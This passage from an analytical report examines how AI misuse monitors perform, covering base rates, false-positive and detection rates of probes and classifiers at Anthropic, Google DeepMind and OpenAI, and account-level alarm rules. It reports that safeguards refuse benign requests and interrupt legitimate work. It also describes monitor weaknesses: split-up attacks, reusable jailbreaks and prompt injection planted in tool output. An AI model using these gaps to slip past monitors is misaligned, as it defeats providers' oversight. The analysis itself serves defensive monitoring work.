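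The false positive rate also has to be measured on the same traffic as the flag rate. One of Cunningham and colleagues' earlier systems, set to flag 0.1% of the WildChat conversations, flagged only 0.038% of Claude's own traffic. Putting the WildChat figure into the formula would give a base rate below zero. The four systems that Cunningham and colleagues list flagged between 0.036% and 0.073% of Claude traffic. If the traffic was similar for all four, much of that spread probably comes from differences in their false positive rates.

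The flag rate sets an upper limit on the base rate. Flagged hazardous exchanges cannot outnumber all flagged exchanges, so π cannot exceed F/d. If Anthropic's system catches at least half of hazardous exchanges, at most one exchange in 1,000 is hazardous.

A provider can do better by having people review the alarms. Precision times the flag rate gives only a minimum for the base rate, but dividing by the detection rate adds the missed cases:

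π = P · F / d

If the monitor flagged 0.05% of exchanges and reviewers judged 0.2% of those hazardous, it would be catching one hazardous exchange per million exchanges. The base rate would then be 1.1 in a million if the monitor detected 90% of hazardous exchanges, or 14 in a million if it detected 7%. This method does not require the false positive rate, but it depends on the reviewers' judgement and on a detection rate that holds for real attackers.

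### What random audits could establish

Measuring the detection rate on real traffic requires reviewing exchanges the monitor did not flag, but a simple random sample would almost never contain a hazardous one. Sharma and colleagues found that their classifiers caused additional refusals in 0.38% of 5,000 random conversations, or about 19, which is enough for a rough estimate of that rate. But if reviewers read 5,000 random exchanges and found nothing hazardous, they could conclude with 95% confidence only that the base rate was below about 1 in 1,700. At a base rate of one in a million, a sample of that size has a 0.5% chance of containing even one hazardous exchange.

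A stratified audit uses reviewers' time better. The provider sorts exchanges into groups by monitor score, has people read a random sample from each group, and scales the findings up to the size of the group. The next table applies this to the running example, with traffic divided in the same proportions as in Cunningham and colleagues' cascade. It assumes that 90 of the 100 hazardous exchanges are in the flagged group, and that reviewers read 10,000 exchanges from each group without mistakes.

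| Group | Exchanges a day | Hazardous | Expected finds | Likely conclusion, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 50,000 | 90 | 18 | About 50 to 140 hazardous a day |
| Passed to the second classifier, then cleared | 5,450,000 | 8 | 0.015 | At most about 1,600 a day |
| Never passed on | 94,500,000 | 2 | 0.0002 | At most about 28,000 a day |

After 30,000 readings, the provider would have a good estimate of its precision and a firm minimum for the base rate, about one in two million. But it could not rule out a base rate as high as 1 in 3,300 or a detection rate below 1%. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the last group, which is so large that even a tiny share of undetected hazardous exchanges would greatly change both rates. Showing that this group contained at most 100 hazardous exchanges a day would require reading about 2.8 million of its exchanges. At a minute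 each, this would take one person about 24 working years.

Language models could review the samples, but any reviewer, human or machine, makes mistakes. If a reviewer wrongly judged one in 1,000 harmless exchanges to be hazardous, the sample from the last group would yield about ten false positives. Scaled up to the whole group, these would give an estimate of 94,500 hazardous exchanges a day, when the group really contains two. A second, more careful review could remove most of the obvious mistakes, but it could not settle cases like the five that Anthropic investigated.

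Audits are much better at measuring common uses than rare ones. If 1% of exchanges concerned biology, a random sample of 10,000 would contain about 100 of them, and the provider could estimate the share to within about a fifth of its value. It could then measure how often the monitor flags ordinary biology questions. But an audit can't cover exchanges the provider doesn't store, and some customers have agreements under which it stores none.

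### Plausible ranges

The ranges in the last table count hazardous content and malicious cyber activity, whether or not anyone has proved that a user meant harm. The low ends assume that providers noticed every case, and the high ends for accounts assume that they noticed only one in 100. The high end for biological exchanges is Claude's flag rate, which is higher than a rate for biology alone would be because Anthropic's classifiers also cover chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. The biology rows include poisons because the ChatGPT figures do.

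For biology, the estimated rate of hazardous use per exchange spans such a wide range that it barely limits what share of alarms could be correct. If a monitor flags 0.05% of exchanges, every alarm could be correct at the high end of the range, but at most one in 18,000 could be at the low end.

| Domain and unit | Plausible base rate | Measured or reported | Assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and poisons, per exchange | 1 in 36 million to 1 in 1,000 | "Hundreds" of ChatGPT users in one summer; 0.05% of Claude queries flagged | 500 users with ten hazardous exchanges each, among 2 billion exchanges a day for 90 days; a detection rate of at least 50% |
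| Biology and poisons, per account | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 10,000 | The same "hundreds" of users | 500 cases among 500 million accounts; between 0% and 99% of cases unnoticed |
| Cyber, per exchange | 1 in 600,000 to 1 in 600 | No direct measurement; derived from the row below | An attacker's hazardous exchanges equal 10–100% of an average account's total exchanges |
| Cyber, per account | 1 in 60,000 to 1 in 600 | 832 banned Claude accounts in a year, a subset of cyber bans | 50 million accounts; between 0% and 99% of cases unnoticed |

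## Error rates measured in tests and in production

Providers know more about their monitors' errors than about the base rate, but still less than they need. The two fullest accounts date from January 2026. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured false positives and misses on prompts with known labels, which may not resemble real use. Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic ran a monitor on a month of live traffic, but because nobody knew which exchanges were hazardous, they could measure only its flag rate.

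### Google DeepMind's probes for cyber misuse

Kramár and colleagues built probes that screen prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash for attempts to get help with cyberattacks. They chose this domain partly because it is difficult, since malicious requests look much like questions from people who defend networks and somewhat like everyday programming. The probes score only the model's input, not its reply.

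The main test collections were:

- Ordinary short prompts: coding requests from users of a Google product, with personal information removed.
- Hard negatives: harmless security questions chosen by experts, such as how attackers exploited a known software flaw in the 2017 Equifax breach.
- Long harmless prompts: real coding requests padded with public code until they averaged over 900,000 tokens.
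- Short attacks: requests for help with an attack, which security experts collected and labelled.
- Long attacks: harmful requests placed before, after or inside a similar mass of code.
- Multi-turn attacks: invented conversations that start innocently and become malicious over several messages, along with harmless counterparts that never do.

The training mixture had only 3,175 examples, of which 41 were multi-turn attacks and none was long. The team also chose test prompts of a different kind from those they used to set the threshold. For instance, the ordinary prompts in the final test were all coding requests, while none of those used to set the threshold involved coding. This makes the results more believable than scores on a random slice of the training data, because live traffic also differs from a developer's training data.

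The older kinds of probe did badly on long prompts after training on short ones. Text monitors can fail on long prompts too. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small language model prompted to act as a classifier, missed 55% of the long attacks. Training on long prompts fixed the problem for probes, but it cost much more, largely because the activations of million-token prompts do not fit into the memory of the chips that train the probe. The team therefore looked for designs that could learn from short prompts and still work on long ones.

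All the new designs first pass each token's activations from the model's middle layer through a small neural network. A design called MultiMax then uses several scorers, or heads, and adds up the highest token score from each. This stops the dilution but, in most versions, raises too many false alarms on long text. The team selected a design that combines two rules described earlier. It computes an attention-weighted average inside each 10-token window and keeps the highest average.

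The team also used AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and builds on the versions that score best. It tried about 2,500 designs and closed roughly half the gap between an ordinary attention-weighted probe and a perfect one. The search received some feedback from long prompts, so those prompts are a less strict test of its designs than of the other probes.

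The advantage over older designs may be smaller than it looks. When the team tried their probes on 12 public classification tasks with another model, their plain linear probe had a median AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.94 for logistic regression in earlier work. They attribute the gap to training settings tuned for larger probes, which may also have weakened the linear probe in the cyber tests. On the public tasks, where training and test examples came from the same source, an ordinary attention-weighted probe did about as well as anything else. The windows seem to help mainly when live prompts are much longer than the training prompts.

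### How the threshold weighs false alarms against misses

Kramár and colleagues set each probe's threshold by minimising a weighted average of its error rates:

E = Σ w_i · e_i / Σ w_i

Here e_i is the error rate on collection i, and the weight w_i is 50 for false positives on ordinary prompts, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false positives on hard negatives. One extra percentage point of false positives on ordinary prompts therefore counts as much as ten points of missed attacks. The team used the same measure to choose among 100 training runs that differed only in their random starting weights, but the training itself used the standard loss.

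The ten-to-one weighting against false alarms is less strict than it sounds, because it applies to rates and harmless exchanges vastly outnumber hazardous ones. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, the rule treats one missed attack as about as bad as 1,000 false alarms, and at one in a million, as about as bad as 100,000. A provider that refuses requests that trigger the alarm might not accept either trade-off.

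The selected probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts and 6.7% of hard negatives, and it missed 8.6% of plain short attacks. Suppose the base rate is 1 in 10,000 and all harmless traffic behaves like the ordinary prompts. Bayes's rule then gives

P = (0.0001 × 0.914) / (0.0001 × 0.914 + 0.9999 × 0.007) ≈ 1.3%

Among a million exchanges, 100 of them hazardous, the probe would catch 91 and raise about 7,000 false alarms. If hard negatives made up 1% of harmless traffic, they would account for about 9% of the false alarms, and precision would drop slightly, to 1.2%. Most false alarms would still come from ordinary users, because there are so many of them.

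An earlier version of the objective gave misses a weight of 1 instead of 5, so false alarms on ordinary prompts counted 50 times as much as misses. With those weights, the same design flagged 0.21% of ordinary prompts and 2.0% of hard negatives but missed 16.7% of short attacks. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, its precision would be 3.8%, and the provider would get about 2,100 false alarms and 83 correct alarms per million exchanges, compared with 7,000 and 91 under the later weights. The team abandoned the earlier weights because the miss rates were too high, including 39% on multi-turn attacks, compared with 26% under the later weights.

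Some of these rates rest on few examples. The paper lists 33,132 ordinary short prompts for testing, enough to make their 0.7% rate fairly exact. The percentages for hard negatives, however, are consistent with a test set of only 149 questions, of which the selected probe flagged 10. The true rate for such questions could plausibly be from 4% to 12%. The percentages for long attacks are consistent with a set of 231, of which the probe missed 7.

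Kramár and colleagues do not report how often the probes now running on Gemini flag live traffic.

### Anthropic's cascade of a probe and a text classifier

Anthropic developed its monitor from the two text classifiers that Sharma and colleagues described in 2025. They trained both on examples that a language model generated from a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about permitted and forbidden content. The prototype that outside testers attacked refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic, which made it far too strict for customers. Better training and more rules about harmless content reduced the refusal rate to about 1.74% for a system covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The often-quoted 0.38% is for a system that covered only chemical weapons.

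Cunningham and colleagues replaced the two classifiers with one that reads each reply together with its prompt, partly because attackers could get the model to answer in code words that looked innocent without the prompt. This "exchange classifier" needed more compute, so they then looked for ways to use less. The table compares the four designs they list.

| Design | Computation, relative to the older design | Live queries refused |
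|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers (older design) | 100% | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% |
| Small text classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and text classifier together | 3.5% | 0.050% |

In the last design, a linear probe reads the activations of every layer of Claude Sonnet 4.5 while the model writes. If the probe's score passes a low threshold, the exchange goes to a text classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. The system then combines both scores:

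z = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier

If the probe gave an exchange a score of 2 and the text classifier gave it −3, the combined score would be −0.25. With a final threshold of 0, the system would let the reply continue. The classifier's score can therefore outweigh a moderately high probe score, but the probe's score still affects the result after the exchange goes to the classifier.

The probe is trained with the smoothed, softmax-weighted loss described earlier. Cunningham and colleagues found that it did worse when trained on the highest score so far, an approach from the 2025 classifiers, or with windows much shorter or longer than 16 tokens. These experiments used Claude Sonnet 4, and the labels were graded scores from a text classifier fine-tuned from the same model. Yes-or-no labels worked about as well. Using more than a quarter of the available training examples did not improve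 the probe.

The probe's 1.4% or so is an attack success rate, the share of attempts that both got past the probe and drew out harmful detail. Such a rate can be low because many attempts would have failed anyway. Sharma and colleagues found that even a model without safety training gave harmful detail in only about 16% of a sample of testers' attempts, probably because testers had changed the questions to get them past the safeguards. With both classifiers the rate was 0.5%, so the defences had stopped about 97% of the attacks that could have worked, not 99.5%. If the newer collection of attempts were similar and the 1.4% also counted attempts that could never have worked, the probe would have missed about 9% of the harmful exchanges.

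The live test in December 2025 was a shadow deployment, in which the system scored real traffic without blocking anything. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic and the combined score flagged 0.05%, so fewer than one in 100 escalated exchanges were flagged. In separate tests, paid testers had less success attacking the finished system than attacking the three earlier designs.

### Why 0.05% is not the false positive rate

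The 0.05% flag rate includes both correct and false alarms. If the system caught 90% of hazardous exchanges, and 1 in 10,000 exchanges were hazardous, its false positive rate would be 0.041% and its precision 18%. If only one in a million were hazardous, its false positive rate would be nearly 0.05% and its precision 0.18%. The low flag rate is therefore almost no evidence about whether the refusals are correct.

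Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, which suggests an almost eightfold improvement. The two figures differ in several ways:

- The 0.38% is an increase over the refusals the model already made, while the 0.05% is the share of queries that the new system itself would refuse.
- The older figure counts conversations and the newer one counts queries. If conversations averaged five queries and each flag fell in a different conversation, 0.05% of queries would be 0.25% of conversations.
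- The older system covered only chemical weapons. The newer one covers a wider range of weapons, which makes its low rate more impressive.

The table above offers a closer comparison, although its rows come from different periods and some of the designs protected different models. Anthropic's later version of the two-classifier design refused 0.073% of live queries, so most of the apparent improvement came before the probe was added. The new system also refused slightly more queries than the cascade of two text classifiers, 0.050% against 0.036%. The probe did clearly reduce computation, by a factor of about eight compared with that cascade.

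Running the test in shadow mode may also have lowered the flag rate. When a live system refuses a request, users often rephrase it and try again, and each new attempt can raise another flag. In shadow mode, users get the model's answer or its own refusal, so they have less reason to try again.

### OpenAI's two-tier monitor

OpenAI screens conversations about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity in two tiers, a design that Cunningham and colleagues trace to its 2025 system cards for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5. The first tier checks only whether a message concerns one of these subjects, so it should flag even harmless messages, such as a student's question about cell division. If a message is flagged, the second tier, a language model trained to reason about safety rules, classifies the reply by category of threat, if any, and blocks high-risk replies.

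In the two larger GPT-5.6 models, Sol and Terra, OpenAI added activation classifiers alongside the older text-based topic classifiers, and a flag from either kind sends the message to the second tier. With GPT-5.6, OpenAI also began using activation classifiers in higher-risk settings to detect signs that the model is about to write something harmful. If one fires, the system pauses the reply while a separate check reviews the content, then resumes or ends it. A false alarm from the activation classifier causes only a short pause, unless the second check also wrongly flags the content.

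OpenAI published recall, another name for the detection rate, for the complete two-tier system.

| | Prompts | Replies | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 87.7% | 89.7% | 94.8% |
| Cybersecurity | 74.9% | 79.8% | 80.6% |

Errors also seem to coincide within a single system. Judging by the overall figures, misses on prompts and misses on replies tend to occur in the same conversations. If all three columns describe the same conversations and an alarm on either part counts as a detection, independent errors would leave 1.3% of biology cases undetected, but the actual figure is 5.2%. In cybersecurity, independent errors would leave 5.1% undetected, compared with an actual 19.4%, and checking the prompt as well as the reply raises the detection rate by less than one percentage point.

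These percentages describe performance on a test that OpenAI built to be difficult, not on the hazardous exchanges in everyday traffic. The test used borderline cases from real traffic, conversations supplied by OpenAI's investigators and invented examples of behaviour the company had not seen in use. The difficult cases probably lower recall, but cases that investigators already knew about may be easier to catch than those nobody has noticed, which would raise it. In a separate early test on scenarios involving novel biological threats, the safeguards caught 93.5% of testers' key prompts.

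The GPT-5.6 card gives no false positive rate or precision for the monitor. If 1 in 10,000 exchanges is hazardous, a monitor that catches 94.8% of them needs a false positive rate below about 0.0095% for at least half its alarms to be correct. The recall figures don't show whether OpenAI's system is close to that rate.

OpenAI kept the same design for GPT-6 Astra and reported an outside test that measured both kinds of error. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, sent the protected model requests it should refuse and benign requests it should answer. Astra refused 82.9% of the first group, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it also refused 4.7% of the benign requests, up from 1%. The test counts the model's own refusals together with the monitor's blocks, so it is impossible to tell which layer caused the changes.

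OpenAI warned users before the launch that Astra's safeguards might slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including long-running agent tasks and work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. The warning also covered the monitors for the model's own misbehaviour. OpenAI gave no estimate in the warning of how often these interruptions would occur.

### Probes compared with text monitors

Whether a probe does as well as a text monitor depends on which text monitor is used and how strictly the probe and the monitor are set. Kramár and colleagues compared their probes with Gemini models prompted to act as classifiers. The precision column in the next table assumes a base rate of 1 in 10,000 and harmless traffic that resembles the ordinary prompts.

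| Classifier | Ordinary prompts flagged | Hard negatives flagged | Short attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.25% | 14.1% | 8.6% | 13.5% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.20% | 6.7% | 16.0% | 20.8% | 4.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.75% | 25.5% | 11.4% | 27.4% | 1.2% |
| Selected probe | 0.7% | 6.7% | 8.6% | 26.3% | 1.3% |
| Same design, stricter weights | 0.21% | 2.0% | 16.7% | 39.4% | 3.8% |
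| AlphaEvolve probe | 0.1% | 5.4% | 9.7% | 32.0% | About 8% |

Flash and the selected probe missed the same share of short attacks. Flash raised about a third as many false alarms as the probe on ordinary prompts, but twice as many on hard negatives. Pro is most fairly compared with the probe with stricter weights, because both flagged about 0.2% of ordinary prompts. They missed nearly the same share of short attacks, and the probe flagged fewer hard negatives. Pro missed far fewer of the conversations that gradually turned malicious (21%, compared with 39% for the probe). A short window may be poorly suited to detecting harm that builds up over several messages, although attention-weighted probes without windows also missed many of these attacks.

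The ranking depends on how heavily false alarms are weighted against misses. When false alarms on ordinary prompts counted ten times as much as misses, Flash had a weighted error of 2.0% and the selected probe 2.6%. At 50 to 1, the same probe design had 0.9% and Flash 1.3%. In the paper's main results table, Flash and Pro both score better than every probe trained only on short prompts, which does not match the paper's statement that one of its probes outperforms all the language models. The differences are small, though, and the error bars are wide. Probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run, so nearly matching the language models is a strong result. Sending about 8% of prompts on to Flash gave a lower error than using either the probe or Flash alone, again with wide error bars.

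Prompted models are a weaker comparison than models trained for the task. Sharma and colleagues found that fine-tuned classifiers based on a small Claude model stopped more attacks than a larger Claude model prompted to do the same job, refused fewer harmless conversations and cost less. Providers also have less control over how strict a prompted model is. The Google team tried nine prompts, and those that reduced false alarms let more attacks through, at a fairly constant ratio.

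Cunningham and colleagues compared their probe with text classifiers trained on the same kind of data, with each set to flag 0.1% of WildChat conversations. On about 7,000 exchanges from testers whose work was not in the training data, the probe did better than a very small text classifier and almost as well as one based on Haiku 4.5. But as noted earlier, the probe flagged more benign scientific requests than the Haiku-based classifier. If Anthropic had matched the two on scientific questions instead, the probe would have needed a higher threshold and would have caught fewer attacks, though the paper does not report how many fewer.

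Probes and text classifiers work well together, and their errors overlap less than those of two text classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues measured this overlap by comparing how each pair of monitors ranked the same attempted jailbreaks. They chose the best weighting of the scores for each pair on the test set itself, which slightly inflates the results, but weighting a probe and a text classifier equally worked almost as well. The 2024 workshop paper *Activation Monitoring* had already reported that probes' errors were uncorrelated with those of text classifiers. A plausible explanation is that text classifiers built from similar models make similar mistakes, while the probe uses the protected model's internal activations.

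Neither comparison establishes how the methods perform at the very low false positive rates that a provider would need for precise alarms. Even at a false positive rate of 1%, ten times the limit Anthropic used on WildChat, McKenzie and colleagues' best probe detected fewer high-stakes cases than their best language-model monitor. For now, the evidence is stronger for using a probe as a low-compute screen before a text classifier than for replacing the classifier with a probe.

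### Which figures come from realistic traffic

The published rates differ greatly in how closely their test material resembles what a deployed monitor sees.

| Published figure | Test material | Resemblance to live traffic |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5% escalated and 0.05% flagged (Anthropic, 2026) | A month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 | It is live traffic, but unlabelled |
| 0.38-point rise in refusals (Anthropic, 2025) | 5,000 random Claude.ai conversations | Close, but the sample is small |
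| 0.7% false positives (Google DeepMind) | Coding prompts from a Google product | Close for coding, unknown for other uses |
| 1.2% false positives on long prompts (Google DeepMind) | Real requests padded with public code | Partial |
| 6.7% false positives on hard negatives (Google DeepMind) | Questions chosen by experts | Realistic in content, but not in proportion |
| 8.6% misses (Google DeepMind) | Attacks collected by experts | Unknown |
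| 94.8% and 80.6% recall (OpenAI) | Deliberately difficult cases, some from real traffic | Partial |
| 82.9% of harmful requests refused, 95.3% of benign ones allowed (SecureBio) | An outside organisation's test set | Unknown |

The figures from realistic traffic all measure how often a monitor fires, and the detection rates all come from attacks that somebody collected, invented or already knew about. The selected probe's precision of 1.3% is calculated from a false positive rate on coding requests, a detection rate on experts' examples and an assumed base rate. If the false positive rate were 0.07% instead of 0.7%, the precision would rise to about 12%.

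Anthropic could estimate its system's precision by having people review a sample of the exchanges flagged in the shadow deployment, but Cunningham and colleagues report no such review.

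## Counting alarms per query, per task and per account

A false positive rate of 0.05% could mean one false alarm in 2,000 queries, 2,000 agent tasks or 2,000 accounts, which would describe very different monitors. A monitor that checks every step of a long task has many chances to raise a false alarm, so its false positive rate is higher per task than per step. Waiting for several alarms from the same account before flagging it can make false flags extremely rare, but only if a harmless user's false alarms are nearly independent of one another.

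### From steps to tasks

False alarms add up over the steps of a task as they do over the tokens of a long text. If each of n harmless steps has an independent probability p of raising one, the probability of at least one in the task is again 1 − (1 − p)^n. Gao works this out for p at 5%: it is 22.6% for five steps, 40.1% for ten and 64.2% for twenty. Real steps are not independent, and in that case the rate per step only limits the rate per task to a range:

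p ≤ rate per task ≤ min(1, n · p)

If a monitor has a 5% false-alarm rate on each step of a ten-step task, between 5% and 50% of harmless tasks will trigger at least one false alarm. The rate is 5% if the false alarms are concentrated in one task in twenty, with an alarm on all ten steps, and 50% if each false alarm falls in a different task. More testing on single steps cannot narrow this range, because the monitor would have the same 5% rate on each step in both cases.

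*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* counts false alarms per agent run, so a harmless run counts as a false alarm if any part of it is flagged. It allows false alarms in at most 10% of harmless runs. If a monitor checked 35 messages in each run and its errors were independent, meeting that limit would require a false positive rate of at most about 0.3% per message.

Detection rates can mislead in the same way, because a hazardous task also contains harmless steps and most scoring rules give credit for an alarm on any step. If a task starts with ten harmless steps, a monitor with a 5% false positive rate per step would "catch" 40% of such tasks before anything hazardous happened. The benchmark therefore gives credit only if the first alarm comes between the agent's first harmful commitment and the moment it carries out the attacker's goal. When attackers split a harmful project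 into innocent-looking requests, this window had a median length of ten messages. Monitors that judged the agent's actions reached an AUROC of 0.95 on these projects, but they were also poor at raising the first alarm within the window.

### A high AUROC without a usable alarm

Gao's main experiment shows how many problems can arise in turning a good probe into a working alarm. It studied hijacked agents, not hazardous knowledge, but any activation monitor could have the same problems. The agent, a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model, worked in AgentDojo, a test environment with simulated tools such as email, banking and Slack. Each case combined a user's task with a malicious instruction planted in a tool's output. Just after the agent read the planted text, a probe predicted from the agent's activations whether it would obey.

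The agent attempted each case ten times, since a model that picks its words partly at random may obey on one attempt and not on the next. Gao counted alarms per case. A case was a false alarm if any safe attempt raised an alarm, and a detection if any unsafe attempt did. Of the 82 cases in the final test, 75 included a safe attempt and 38 an unsafe one, so 31 counted in both groups. Gao had set the thresholds in advance on other cases.

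| Monitor | False alarms, 5% limit | Caught, 5% limit | False alarms, 10% limit | Caught, 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on averaged activations | 0 of 75 | 0 of 38 | 0 of 75 | 4 of 38 |
| Probe on the last token | 0 of 75 | 2 of 38 | 14 of 75 (18.7%) | 20 of 38 |
| Text-based predictor | 2 of 75 | 2 of 38 | 15 of 75 (20%) | 22 of 38 |
| Last-token probe and text combined | 0 of 75 | 1 of 38 | 15 of 75 (20%) | 22 of 38 |

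The probe on averaged activations had the best AUROC, 0.92 over single attempts, yet it caught none of the 38 unsafe cases at the 5% limit. The choice of unit probably explains part of this, because each harmless case has ten attempts in which to produce an extreme score, which raises the threshold. When Gao recalculated with one attempt per case, the text-based predictor caught 5 of 14 unsafe cases at the 5% limit, compared with 2 of 38 with ten attempts. Gao did this analysis after seeing the original results, and the numbers are small.

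At the 10% limit, three of the monitors raised about twice as many false alarms as intended. If the test cases had resembled those used to set the last-token probe's threshold, the probability of 14 or more false alarms would have been only 0.17%, so the new tasks evidently differed in some way that affected its false alarm rate. Every correct alarm at the 5% limit came from the Slack tasks, a large difference between tasks that can't be seen in the overall averages.

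The 38 unsafe cases fell short of the minimum of 40 that Gao had set in advance, so the detection rates are rough. Still, if the cases were independent, catching none of 38 would rule out a true detection rate above about 8% with 95% confidence.

### How many harmless cases a threshold needs

The sample-size formula from the background section, m ≥ log(0.05) / log(1 − α), also depends on the unit, because m is the number of independent harmless queries, tasks or accounts. If a threshold's true false positive rate is α, the probability that none of the m units scores above it is (1 − α)^m, and the formula keeps this probability at or below 5%. At 95% confidence, a limit of 5% requires 59 units, and a limit of one in a million requires about 3 million. With more units than the minimum, the provider can let some score above the threshold, so it can set a lower threshold that catches more harmful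 units. Gao had 100 harmless AgentDojo cases for setting thresholds, enough to use the second-highest score for the 5% limit and the fifth-highest for the 10% limit.

In a second experiment, with an agent that operated customer-management software through a browser, Gao had only 23 independent harmless task templates for setting thresholds, and even a 10% limit requires 29. The test runs contained 2,237 scored steps, but steps from the same template are not independent evidence. Although the probe had an AUROC of 0.87, Gao's procedure set the threshold to infinity, so the monitor never fired. Gao did not count the resulting absence of false alarms as a success.

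A test can have far fewer independent samples than it appears to. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) tested monitors that look for suspicious groups of accounts week by week. One monitor raised no false alarms in 960 test windows, which would put its false positive rate below 0.3% if the windows were independent. But all the windows came from the same 24 weeks, and users in the same week react to the same events. With 24 independent units, the result shows only that the rate is below about 12%.

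A provider that collects 3 million harmless queries may have the same problem. If the queries came from 100,000 users who sent 30 each, and each user's queries tended to trigger the monitor together or not at all, the sample would be little more informative than 100,000 independent queries. It could then support a limit of about 1 in 33,000 rather than 1 in a million.

### Evidence that builds up over an account

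Counting by account helps the provider if attackers need many queries. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) says that making a known biological weapon is a complex process that probably takes months, so a non-expert would likely need "dozens of queries" over weeks or months. Anthropic therefore worries most about jailbreaks that work across many queries without making the answers worse.

Anthropic is not certain of this. It accepts that someone might get a detailed plan in one session and carry it out without further help, and it is less confident in its safeguards if short interactions are enough. Its August report still rated sustained use as riskier. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), agrees that it probably is, but objects that an attacker may be stuck on only one or a few bottlenecks, which a single interaction could remove. Counting alarms per account would do little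 against such an attacker.

For attackers who do need sustained help, even a mediocre probe can be enough. Suppose a provider flags an account when at least three of its 30 queries trigger an alarm. If each query does so independently with probability q, the probability of a flag is

1 − (1 − q)^30 − 30 · q · (1 − q)^29 − 435 · q² · (1 − q)^28

The three subtracted terms are the probabilities of zero, one and two alarms. With a detection rate of 50%, only about one in 2.3 million attackers who send 30 hazardous queries would escape the flag. With a false positive rate of 0.05%, the rule flags about one harmless user in 2 million. An alarm on one query multiplies the odds of misuse by 1,000, while a flag on the account multiplies them by about 2 million. An attacker who hid ten hazardous queries among 20 harmless ones would still have about a 95% chance of being flagged.

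Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, tested whether pooling evidence by user improves detection. They split two projects, a phishing kit and a firebomb, into harmless-looking parts and had AI agents carry out each part in a separate conversation. A detector that judged each conversation alone caught 44.6% of the attacks, while their detector, Magnet, caught 75.0%. Magnet lists which components of known attacks the model supplied in each conversation, such as a form that captures passwords. It then merges the lists for each user ID and flags a user whose merged list covers enough of any one attack.

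Precision was about 95% for both detectors, but Isak and Dressman had balanced the test set. If half of the 336 scenarios were attacks, Magnet's false positive rate was about 3.6%. With one attacker in 10,000 accounts, its precision would be about 0.2%. Pooling solved the problem of split projects in many cases, but it still produced too many false alarms for use where attackers are rare.

### Harmless users who trigger repeated alarms

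The account rule looks so good in the example because it treats a user's false alarms as independent, which a virologist's are not. Suppose each of a virologist's routine queries has a 20% chance of triggering an alarm. The rule would then flag the virologist with a probability of about 96%. A 20% rate is plausible, since Sharma and colleagues' text classifiers flagged 26% of a set of graduate-level science questions.

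| Chance of an alarm per query | Chance of at least 3 alarms in 30 queries |
|---|---|
| 0.05% | 1 in 2 million |
| 1% | 1 in 300 |
| 5% | 19% |
| 6.7% | 33% |
| 20% | 96% |

The 6.7% row uses the rate at which Kramár and colleagues' selected probe flagged harmless security questions. At low rates, a user's chance of being flagged grows with the cube of their false-alarm rate per query, so a user who triggers ten times as many false alarms is about 1,000 times as likely to be flagged. A small group of specialists can therefore make up most of the flagged users. The next table assumes 100 million accounts that send 30 queries each, with 100 attackers and 10,000 virologists among them.

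| Group | Accounts | Alarms on queries | Flagged accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 100 | 1,500 | 100 |
| Virologists | 10,000 | 60,000 | 9,560 |
| Everyone else | 99,989,900 | 1,500,000 | 50 |

Virologists cause 4% of the false alarms on queries but more than 99% of the false flags on accounts. Their presence reduces the share of flagged accounts that belong to attackers from two-thirds to 1%. The provider could easily miss this effect in advance, because the virologists raise the average false positive rate per query only from 0.05% to 0.052%. To predict how a rule for flagging accounts will perform, a provider has to measure how false alarms are distributed among users.

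Correlated false alarms cluster in fewer tasks. This lowers the false positive rate if a single alarm is enough to flag a task, but raises it if a flag requires several alarms.

There is some evidence that real safeguards burden specialists in this way. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* reports, based on the firm's own testing, that legitimate security professionals trigger Claude Fable's cyber safeguards during routine work.

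A monitor's misses can be correlated too. A detection rate of 50% might mean that each query gives every attacker an even chance of being caught, or that the monitor always catches half of the attackers and never catches the rest. In the second case, the account rule flags only half of the attackers, no matter how many queries each one sends. The reusable jailbreaks that most concern Anthropic would produce this pattern if they also fooled the monitor.

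One remedy is to require more alarms, such as 11 in 30 queries. The rule would then flag about 260 virologists instead of 9,560, along with 95 of the 100 attackers, and precision would rise from 1% to 27%. But this works only on attackers whose queries are nearly all hazardous. Someone who hid ten hazardous queries among 20 harmless ones would almost never reach 11 alarms.

Magnet's way of counting might help more because it merges lists, so ten questions about the same technique add only one component. However, Isak and Dressman took their harmless examples from ordinary conversations and failed attacks, so their results do not show how Magnet would treat a specialist. If a virologist and an attacker send the same queries, no way of counting alarms can tell them apart without outside information, for example from a programme that verifies users.

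### Waiting for more signals

*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* calls a rule that acts after a fixed number of alarms an m-strike policy. Such a rule ignores queries that don't trigger an alarm, though they are also evidence of whether the user is an attacker. In the example, each alarm multiplies the odds that the user is an attacker by 1,000, and each query without an alarm roughly halves them. Suppose one user in a million is an attacker who sends only hazardous queries. If a new user's first three queries all trigger alarms, the odds rise to 1,000 to 1 that the user is an attacker. If only three of the user's 30 queries trigger alarms, the other 27 lower the odds to about 1 to 130,000, because such an attacker would typically have triggered about 15 alarms.

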